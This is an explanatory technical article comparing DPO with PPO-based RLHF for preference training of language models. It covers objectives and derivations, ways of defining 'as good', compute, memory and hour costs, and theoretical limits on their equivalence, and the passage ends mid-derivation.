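# Whether cheaper preference-based training aligns language models as well as expensive training, and how the claim is tested

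## Preference-based training and the claim that a cheaper version is as good

Preference-based training adjusts a language model according to judgements about which of two responses is better. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Pre-training gives a model fluency and broad knowledge, but a model that has only been pre-trained may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. People can often compare two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons and train the model on those.

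Preference-based training methods differ widely in cost. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to score responses, then train the language model to score well, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that replaces the scoring model and the reinforcement learning with a single loss, a number that training reduces.

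A team with a fixed budget and a set of preference comparisons can either build the PPO pipeline or run DPO and spend the savings on more data or a larger model. What might it lose by choosing DPO?

Developers still face a version of this choice, though many now use both kinds of method. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly released models, describes training with DPO and then reinforcement learning, with gains at each stage. The reinforcement learning stage largely rewards outputs that a program can check, such as answers to maths problems, so the gain after DPO doesn't show whether PPO would have made better use of the same comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that covers training recipes up to 2026, Lambert calls methods like DPO far simpler but judges that reinforcement learning methods "continue to win out". He concedes that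 the advantage is hard to quantify.

### The expensive pipeline, step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models from GPT-3. The models are long out of date, but later work simplifies or replaces the same steps.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the model was trained to imitate them. Later steps use two copies of the resulting model. One copy continues training and is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The other stays frozen and serves as the reference model, from which the policy should not drift too far.

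The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, with most of the responses coming from the SFT models. Each ranking yields a set of preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the pairs contain a good deal of disagreement, which affects any method trained on them.

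To turn pairs into scores, the pipeline needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r$ and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

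Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities. The model puts all responses to a prompt on one scale, so it cannot represent a group of people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

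The third step fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Ouyang and colleagues started from an SFT model, swapped its last layer for one that outputs a score, and trained it to lower

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, with $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\phi$ the reward model's adjustable weights. The loss falls as the chosen response pulls ahead. In a cross-validation test, their reward models predicted the preferences of contractors whose labels they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed among themselves, and it's a long way from certainty.

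Only then does PPO begin. The policy receives a prompt, writes a response, and gets a score from the reward model. PPO then shifts the policy's weights, in deliberately small steps, so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. A further network, the value model, estimates what score to expect, so that the size of each step depends on whether a response did better or worse than expected. No human labels enter at this stage: Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 bare prompts. The whole procedure aims at this objective:

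$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\theta$ stands for its weights, the only thing that changes during this step.
- $x\sim\mathcal{D}$ means that the prompt comes from a collection $\mathcal{D}$; $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the policy itself writes the response. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over both.
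- $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when policy and reference give every response the same probability and grows as they part.
- $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. If the policy makes a response twenty times as probable as the reference does, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty takes about 0.3 points off that response's reward.

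The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from a limited range of responses, and its scores mean little far outside that range. Without the penalty, the policy will find text that scores well but reads badly. Researchers call this over-optimisation, where further training raises the reward model's score while real quality falls. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which reduces this risk but also leaves less room for improvement.

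### The cheaper loss

DPO keeps the SFT model and the preference pairs, and drops the rest. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that the objective above has a known best solution to write a loss on the policy directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \text{where}\quad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

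The average $\mathbb{E}$ now runs over the preference pairs. The fraction is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and $s_\theta$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of that fraction. The formula has the same form as the reward model's loss, with $s_\theta$ in place of the reward model's score. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues reported that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

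The loss depends only on the margin between the two terms. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6*, a talk from the course that goes with his book, that the chosen response can therefore become less probable too, as long as the rejected one falls faster. If training halves the probability of the chosen response and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth of its starting value, the loss on that pair still drops from 0.69 to 0.62 at $\beta = 0.1$. The lost probability shifts to other responses, and the pair does not determine which ones.

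According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), DPO saves resources because it needs no reward model, no value model, and no slow generation of responses during training.

### Offline and online training

Dropping the generation step changes more than the cost of training. For example, a preference pair might contain two responses to the prompt "My landlord wants to keep my deposit. What can I do?" The chosen response suggests asking for an itemised list of deductions and checking the lease. The rejected response only advises the tenant to see a lawyer.

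Offline training, such as standard DPO, uses only a fixed set of response pairs. If the policy starts answering legal questions by citing a statute that doesn't exist, and no pair contains an answer like that, no term in the loss pushes directly against it. Online training, such as PPO, uses responses that the policy samples as it learns, so the reward model can score an answer that cites the invented statute. A low score makes such answers rarer, but a high score makes them more common. The reward model might give a high score if it was trained mostly on comparisons in which confident legal answers won.

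*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training with the same loss and the same prompts, changing only where the responses came from. It also gave a reason to doubt that online training must perform better. In RLHF, the reward model learns from the same pairs that an offline method would use, so sampling fresh responses adds no new human judgement.

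Comparing PPO with DPO changes both the loss and the source of the responses. Iterative DPO makes it possible to change only the source, because it keeps the DPO loss but trains in rounds, each on newly sampled and newly labelled responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a version that first fits a separate preference model and later applies the ordinary DPO loss to sampled responses. In that paper's experiments, this version consistently beat offline DPO, but it also brings back much of the expense that offline DPO avoids. A claim that DPO matches PPO is therefore hard to assess without knowing which version of DPO was used.

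### What "as good" might mean

Rafailov and colleagues claimed that DPO can align language models "as well as or better than existing methods", including PPO-based RLHF. They based this on experiments in sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and listed larger models and unfamiliar inputs as open questions. They also made the mathematical claim that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF. People have since merged the two claims into "DPO is as good as PPO", which can mean at least three things: the two methods have the same optimum, they get the same benchmark score, or DPO is no worse on any outcome that matters.

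DPO and RLHF with PPO can be proved to have the same optimal policy, given the same preference pairs, the same $\beta$ and the same reference model, but later work attaches conditions to this result. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other minimisers that PPO would not produce. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make the equivalence depend on how good the reference model already is. A team with a budget should also be careful about relying on a shared optimum. Real training runs stop early and use a finite, noisy set of pairs, so two methods that would reach the same policy with unlimited data and training can be far apart when the money runs out.

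A team can train two models with different methods and run the same benchmarks on both, but how much equal scores establish depends on how the tests are combined. Ivison and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models built on Llama 2 with PPO and DPO on five preference datasets. PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher across six categories of test, which many readers would call a tie. But PPO led by 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Nearly all of the safety lead came from one dataset, made up of votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. If coding and safety are excluded, DPO leads by an average of 0.3 points. These results are from 2024, on models that are now outdated, so the particular numbers matter less than how easily a small average difference can hide larger differences in opposite directions.

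The team needs to know whether DPO is no worse than PPO on any outcome that matters, which is also the hardest reading of the claim to establish. For each outcome it cares about, the team has to write down the largest loss it would accept in return for the savings. Statisticians call this figure a non-inferiority margin, and it is meaningful only if the team sets it before seeing the results. A service that answers questions about medicines might accept a loss of three points in coding and none in truthfulness; on the averages from Ivison and colleagues, it could choose DPO. Given the same averages, a company building a programming assistant would pay for PPO. Neither choice requires the two methods to share an optimum, since methods with different optima can still produce equally good models.

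### Every measure is a stand-in

These tests all measure alignment indirectly. Ouyang and colleagues defined an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, and chose a substitute measure for each quality. For helpfulness, they asked contractors which response they preferred, while noting that the contractors had not written most of the prompts and might mistake what the user wanted. Measuring honesty would mean comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, which they saw no way to determine. They measured truthfulness instead, using a public set of questions and checking how often the model made things up when summarising a given text. For harm, they first asked contractors whether a response was potentially harmful, but dropped that question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether a response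 contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A method that fits the training labels more closely will therefore not necessarily do better in the evaluation.

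Two training methods can score about the same on one proxy measure and differently on another, as InstructGPT's results show. Training with PPO alone lowered the models' scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and mixing in some of the original pre-training text recovered much of the loss. Contractors' preferences hardly differed between the two versions, so a comparison based only on preferences would have missed the improvement.

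Results can differ even between tests of the same quality. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, DPO and PPO were 0.1 points apart on instruction following, which averages three tests, but PPO led by 3.4 points on one of the three, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the responses. The wording of the question given to such a judge can matter as much as the choice of test. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two summaries better covered the important points, it picked DPO's over PPO's 47% of the time. When they asked it to consider conciseness as well, it picked DPO's 54% of the time. Both figures are close to 50%, but the favored method changed. Human raters who compared summaries from the same two models chose DPO's 58% of the time.

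## What the cheaper methods save and how to count it

How much quality a team should give up for a cheaper method depends on how much the method saves. "Cheaper" can refer to arithmetic operations, memory, hours of hardware time or the price of the data, and a method can save much more on one of these than on another. PPO takes about twice as many operations as DPO, but the gap in hours can be several times larger. When the cost of making the data is included, the method with the shortest training run can be the most expensive.

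### Models in memory

PPO's four models are often of similar size, and PPO updates only the policy and the value model. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. DPO drops both the value model and the reward model, and a few losses also drop the reference model. One of them, SimPO, replaces DPO's ratio with the policy's average log-probability per token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one).

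Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that a model being trained takes far more memory than a frozen one. In a common setup, a frozen model needs 2 bytes per parameter, and a model being trained needs about 16: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes 16 GB frozen and about 128 GB in training. The totals below assume that all the models are this size.

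| Method | Trained | Frozen | Memory before any text comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value model | reward model, reference model | 288 GB |
| GRPO | policy | reward model, reference model | 160 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference model | 144 GB |
| SimPO | policy | none | 128 GB |

Most of the memory DPO saves over PPO comes from dropping the value model. GRPO also drops it, so it needs only 16 GB more than DPO.

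Processing text adds to these memory totals. All four methods store intermediate results during an update. PPO and GRPO also need a cache during generation, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. By Besta and colleagues' formula, a 700-token response from a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 takes about 0.37 GB of cache, so generating 100 responses at once takes 37 GB. Many current models are designed to need less.

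Frozen models are easier to move out of a graphics card's memory than models that are still being trained. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Teach*, trained web-browsing agents with DPO on single consumer graphics cards and kept the reference model in the computer's ordinary memory. Since DPO's responses are fixed, a team can also compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training, and then unload it. PPO can't do this with its value model, which has to keep learning as the policy changes. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, ran PPO with batches of 128 questions and GRPO with batches of 1,024, and gave PPO's extra memory use as the reason.

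### Operations per token

The usual estimate of compute counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token a model processes. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, a forward pass, which computes the model's output, takes about $2ND$ operations. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about $4ND$, so a training update takes about $6ND$ operations in total.

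SFT and SimPO require only that update, so they take 6 operations per parameter per token. DPO also runs every response through the reference model, which brings its total to 8. Zhang and colleagues use the same figures. Although they trained with LoRA, which updates only small added matrices, they count all the model's parameters because the text still passes through the frozen weights.

PPO has more steps. If the four models are the same size, each token costs:

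- 2 to generate
- 2 for the reward model's score
- 2 for the reference model's probabilities
- 2 for the value model's estimate
- 6 to update the policy
- 6 to update the value model

The total for PPO is therefore 20. GRPO has no value model, which removes 8 and leaves 12, or 10 if a program checks the answers instead of a reward model. Published counts can be lower because they omit some steps. Gan and Isola give 14 for PPO and 8 for GRPO, leaving out generation, reward scoring and the value model's estimate before the update. Their PPO figure is 30% below the full count, so comparing totals across papers requires checking which steps each one includes.

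The estimate also ignores attention, the computation that relates each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. According to the formula in Besta and colleagues, attention adds about 1.4% for a typical model of width 4,096 at 700 tokens, but about 65% at 32,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore good enough for chat answers but much too low for models that write out long chains of reasoning.

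### A worked example

Suppose a team has a model with 8 billion parameters and 60,000 preference pairs. Each prompt with one of its responses comes to 700 tokens, and the team goes through the data once. DPO processes both responses in each pair, which makes $60{,}000 \times 2 \times 700 = 84$ million tokens:

$$8 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (84\times10^{6}) \approx 5.4\times10^{18}\ \text{operations}$$

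For PPO, the team first trains a reward model on the same pairs, at 6 operations per parameter and token:

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (84\times10^{6}) \approx 4.0\times10^{18}$$

The policy then writes one response to each of the 60,000 prompts, which makes 42 million tokens at 20 operations each:

$$20 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (42\times10^{6}) \approx 6.7\times10^{18}$$

PPO takes $10.8\times10^{18}$ operations in total, twice as many as DPO. It uses two and a half times as many per token, but it processes one response per prompt where DPO processes two, so most of the gap comes from training the reward model. A team that already has a suitable reward model would need only a quarter more operations for PPO than for DPO.

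Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can do at most 312 trillion operations of this kind per second. At 40% of that speed, DPO would take about 12 chip-hours and PPO about 24.

The factor of two depends heavily on sampling only one response per prompt. GRPO uses fewer operations per token than PPO, but it has to sample several responses per prompt. With eight, it takes $3.2\times10^{19}$ operations even without training a reward model, six times as many as DPO. PPO can also go over each batch of responses more than once, and every additional pass adds 12 operations per parameter per token.

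Iterative DPO saves no computation compared with PPO. If the policy writes two new responses to each prompt and a reward model of the same size labels them, each token takes 12 operations: 2 to generate, 2 to score and 8 for the DPO update. Including the reward model's training, the total is $12.1\times10^{18}$ operations, slightly more than for PPO. Iterative DPO still needs less memory because it doesn't train a value model alongside the policy.

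### Why hours differ more than operations

DPO trains on existing responses, so the hardware can process all the tokens of a response at the same time. PPO and GRPO generate responses during training, and they have to do it one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. Besta and colleagues describe this difference in terms of depth, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. For PPO and GRPO, that chain includes a full pass through the model for every token of the response, while DPO's training loop avoids these sequential passes.

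Generating tokens one by one also uses the chip inefficiently, because the chip has to read every parameter from memory to produce each token. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that is 16 GB. An A100 reads about 2,000 GB per second, so this takes about 8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

Generating many responses together reduces this time, because they can share each reading of the parameters. Suppose 500 of the 700 tokens in the worked example belong to the response, so the policy must generate 30 million tokens. Reading the parameters takes about 67 hours if it generates one response at a time. With 64 at a time, it takes about one hour, plus the time for reading the cache, although the operation count is the same.

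Keeping generation from dominating the running time takes good software. Responses differ in length, and a simple program leaves part of the hardware idle until the longest one in the batch is finished. Besta and colleagues describe systems that score finished responses while the policy is still writing the longer ones, which uses more memory but leaves less hardware idle. A report that PPO took ten times as long as DPO therefore reflects the software used as well as the two methods.

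### Measured hours, and the cost of the data

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports hours on A100 chips for several methods, all applied to the same 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA. It gives no figures for PPO or GRPO, but it covers REINFORCE++, an online method that, like GRPO, works without a value model. It also covers SPPO, which trains in repeated rounds, and the paper's own method, DMAPO.

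| Method | Training data | Generation | Scoring | Training | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10,000 responses | – | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| DPO | 10,000 pairs | – | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| SimPO | 10,000 pairs | – | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 10,000 prompts | – | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| SPPO | 60,000 prompts, three rounds | – | – | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| DMAPO | 1,871 responses | 6.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 | 13.8 |

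A dash means there is no separate entry. For example, REINFORCE++ generates responses, and the time it spends doing so is presumably included in the 4.0 hours of training.

REINFORCE++ took more than three times as long as DPO, although with one response per prompt it would need fewer operations. The reward model had only 0.4 billion parameters, so it accounted for very little of the arithmetic. At 40% of an A100's top speed, a model that small should score 10,000 responses of 700 tokens in under a minute, yet scoring took 2.5 hours. Either the run scored far more responses than that, or nearly all of the time went on something other than arithmetic.

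Operation counts also predict training time poorly for the offline methods. DPO should take 2.7 times as long as SFT here, because it processes twice as many responses at 8 operations instead of 6, but it took only 1.3 times as long. SimPO should have taken a quarter less time than DPO, but the two took the same time. These rounded figures come from one setup, so they're weak evidence about the methods in general, but they're a good reason not to treat a ratio of operations as a ratio of hours.

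DMAPO has by far the shortest training run but the highest total time once data preparation is included. The model wrote four responses to each of 13,559 prompts, and several copies of an 8-billion-parameter model then graded all 54,236 responses. Training used only the 1,871 that every grader rated clearly good or clearly bad. Preparing the data took 13.2 of the 13.8 hours. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves computing from training to data preparation and doesn't reduce the total.

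DPO's 2.0 hours don't include any time for producing data. The 10,000 pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings by an AI model, and other people had already paid for it. Leaving that time out is fair if the team can use a ready-made dataset, but a team that needs pairs about its own products or in its own language will have to make them.

The comparison also changes if a team reuses DMAPO's selected responses for further training runs on the same starting model. Over ten runs, which is not unusual for a team searching for good settings, the average falls to about 1.9 hours per run, slightly below DPO's 2.0. A team can also train PPO's reward model once and use it in many runs, which spreads its training time across them.

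Some data collection can't be included in an operation count. When the small web agents of Zhang and colleagues failed at a task, the system could call GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, to demonstrate a solution, which formed a preference pair with the failed attempt. In one run with DPO on 125 tasks, the system called GPT-4o 87 times, and 41 of those calls produced no usable demonstration. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so nobody outside the company can convert the calls into operations. Zhang and colleagues report them as a separate budget.

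Human labelling can cost far more than DPO saves in computing over PPO. Suppose a person needs three minutes to compare two responses and earns $20 an hour. Labelling the 60,000 pairs in the worked example then takes 3,000 hours and costs $60,000. At $2 per A100-hour, the 12 hours of arithmetic that DPO saves would cost $24. Even if PPO ran ten times slower than its operation count implies, the saving would stay under $500. Both methods need the labels, so labelling doesn't change which is cheaper, but it makes the saving a small part of the total cost. At this scale, DPO's main practical advantages are probably that it fits on fewer chips and takes less engineering. Computing costs matter more for much larger models, for AI-labelled data and for teams that train many times.

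### What a fair cost statement contains

Someone who wants to compare the cost of two methods needs to know:

- the size of every model involved, including reward models and AI judges
- the number of prompts, responses per prompt, tokens per response and passes over the data
- the hardware, the hours and the peak memory, and whether the hours cover generation and scoring
- where the preference labels came from, what they cost, and how many training runs shared them
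- how many runs the team made before the one it reports
- any change in the cost of using the finished model

The last item, the computation needed to run the finished model, is easy to forget. Gan and Isola compare PPO and GRPO with a method that makes thousands of random changes to a model's weights and keeps the 50 versions that do best. They gave all the methods the same training budget, but the system this method produces has to run 50 models for each answer and take a vote. Longer answers also add computation, though less of it. In a test by Yao and colleagues, answers averaged 271 tokens after DPO and 258 after REINFORCE++. If DPO's answers in the worked example were also 13 tokens longer than PPO's, the extra tokens would use up DPO's entire saving in operations after about 26 million answers.

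The meaning of a vague description of added computation also depends on the method being extended. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to DPO or SimPO that keeps the policy's internal representations close to those of the reference model, and describes the extra computation as "modest". DPO already runs the reference model, so the term mainly adds two networks that compare the representations. SimPO doesn't use a reference model, so the term also requires running one, which alone raises SimPO's computation from 6 operations per parameter and token to 8.

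### Matching data or matching compute

Even with complete cost figures, there are two reasonable ways to compare the methods. A data-matched comparison gives both the same preference pairs and lets each use as much computing as it needs. It shows which method produces the better model from the same labels. A compute-matched comparison gives both the same number of operations or chip-hours. In the worked example, DPO could use PPO's compute budget to train on 120,000 pairs instead of 60,000, or to train a 16-billion-parameter model on the original pairs.

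PPO could do better than DPO when both train on the same data, and worse when both use the same amount of compute. A hospital that has 5,000 preference comparisons by specialist doctors and cannot get more should look at data-matched results, while a company that can collect comparisons cheaply from its users but has few chips should look at compute-matched ones.

Whether training is measured in steps or total computing can change the result a good deal. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems, with between 8 and 64 attempts per problem. More attempts gave clearly higher accuracy after the same number of training steps, but each step also did more work. Measured against total computing, accuracy rose only slowly even with 64 attempts. The paper's own method starts the model off with the opening part of a correct solution,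 which first has to be found by sampling until one turns up. Even with that search counted, the paper reports that its method reached the same training accuracy as the best alternative with about half the computing.

A compute-matched comparison depends on an accurate count of operations. Gan and Isola matched methods by training operations and counted 8 operations per parameter per token for GRPO. Including generation raises the count to 10, so their GRPO runs did at least 25% more arithmetic than the nominal budget.

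In Yao and colleagues' comparison, DMAPO used far fewer examples than DPO but almost seven times as many hours, so neither data nor compute was held equal. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4o grades from 1 to 10, DMAPO scored 7.50 and DPO scored 7.08, below the 7.41 the model scored before training. DPO scored 7.35 when trained on 742 pairs from DMAPO's selected responses, which closed nearly two-thirds of the gap without changing DPO's loss. Most of DMAPO's lead therefore seems to have come from the 13.2 hours spent on the data.

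## Why DPO should match reinforcement learning in theory, and where the argument fails

DPO's savings would involve no loss of quality if it always produced the same model as PPO from the same preference pairs. The proof that the two methods share an optimum relies on assumptions that real training only partly meets. Later theoretical work mostly drops one assumption at a time and compares how much worse each method performs.

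### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

For a single prompt $x$, the objective that PPO tries to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose the policy $\pi$ can be any probability distribution over responses. The best one then takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward:

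$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this formula for $r$ and putting the result into the objective gives

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first part does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. So the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which is when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

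For example, suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each, and their rewards differ by 0.2. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 88%. At $\beta = 1$, its probability rises to only 55%.

PPO approaches $\pi^*$ by sampling and adjusting. DPO instead uses the formula backwards, to express the reward in terms of the policy:

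$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ responses of just ten tokens. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels:

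$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

The last step is to replace $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and find the weights that make the observed preferences most probable. The negative logarithm of that probability is the DPO loss. In the example above, the policy with probabilities of 88% and 12% implies a reward gap of $0.1 \times \log(0.88/0.12)$, which is the original 0.2.

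### What the derivation assumes

The algebra is correct, so any disagreement has to be about the assumptions:

- People's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The policy's weights can express the optimum $\pi^*$.
- The preference pairs cover the responses that matter.
- Training reaches the minimum of the loss.

Bradley-Terry can fail even when every individual rater follows it. Suppose half the raters prefer A to B and B to C 95% of the time each, and the other half have no preference. The pooled raters then prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time each. From those rates, Bradley-Terry predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time, but they do so only 75% of the time. DPO and the ordinary reward model both assume Bradley-Terry, so this is a problem for both methods and doesn't by itself favour PPO.

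Minimizing the DPO loss completely is not always desirable. Teams often collect only one label per pair, and if $y_1$ won, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the probability of $y_2$ approaches zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Reward models have a similar flaw, since their loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. But PPO optimizes the finite scores the reward model had when its training stopped, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model.

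Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that the equivalence requires the reward implied by DPO to equal the true reward for every prompt and response. Supervised learning can at best guarantee a small average error on responses like those in the training data.

### A response that no pair contains

Suppose the data consist of one pair, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$, and the model could also write a third response, $y_3$. In the earlier example about a landlord and a deposit, $y_3$ could be the answer that cites an invented statute. Here are a reference model and two policies that training might produce:

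| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Policy A | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| Policy B | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.091 |

Both policies make $y_1$ a hundred times as probable as $y_2$. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, so both policies have a DPO loss of $-\log\sigma(0.1 \times \log 100)$, or about 0.489, at $\beta = 0.1$. Yet Policy A generates $y_3$ about ten times as often as Policy B.

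Xu and colleagues use a more extreme version of this example to prove that DPO has solutions PPO would not produce. Their reference model gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss. PPO cannot produce this policy, because its optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for $y_3$ by some factor, so that probability stays at zero.

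The proof depends on the reference model giving $y_3$ zero probability, but a language model normally gives every response some probability, however small. If the reference model gives $y_3$ 10%, Policy A is the exact optimum for a reward model that scores $y_3$ 0.37 above $y_1$, and Policy B is the exact optimum for one that scores it 0.08 below. Both reward models fit the single pair equally well, so the data constrain a reward model's score for $y_3$ no more than they constrain DPO.

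Xu and colleagues accept that reward models make errors of this kind, but reply that PPO samples responses like $y_3$ during training, so the KL penalty acts on them. In the table, the penalty lowers the objective by 0.18 for Policy A and 0.06 for Policy B. If the reward model scores $y_1$ and $y_3$ about the same, Policy B has the higher objective. DPO's loss has no term that would favour Policy B.

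The penalty gives limited protection, and it works much better against undirected drift than against a reward model that overrates the wrong answer. If the gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ stays at the value the policies imply, the objective favours Policy A once the reward model scores $y_3$ 0.15 above $y_1$, which corresponds to preferring $y_3$ to $y_1$ only 54% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also tested this with eight prompts, eight possible responses and small neural networks. DPO raised the probability of one response that was not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated such responses too, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

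The three-response example assumes that training can set each probability separately. In a real model the responses share weights, so learning from $y_1$ and $y_2$ also changes the probability of $y_3$, sometimes in a useful direction. Song and colleagues consider three responses whose features lie on a line, with one halfway between the others. If the middle response is preferred to one of the end responses in the data, the update favors the response at the other end even more than the middle one. If that response is the best of the three, DPO can learn to produce it even though no pair contains it, and the probability of both responses in the data can fall at the same time.

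### How much the data must cover

Song and colleagues turn the problem of unseen responses into a condition on the reference model, which they assume also wrote the responses in the pairs. For DPO they require global coverage: some constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C \quad\text{for every policy } \pi \text{, prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

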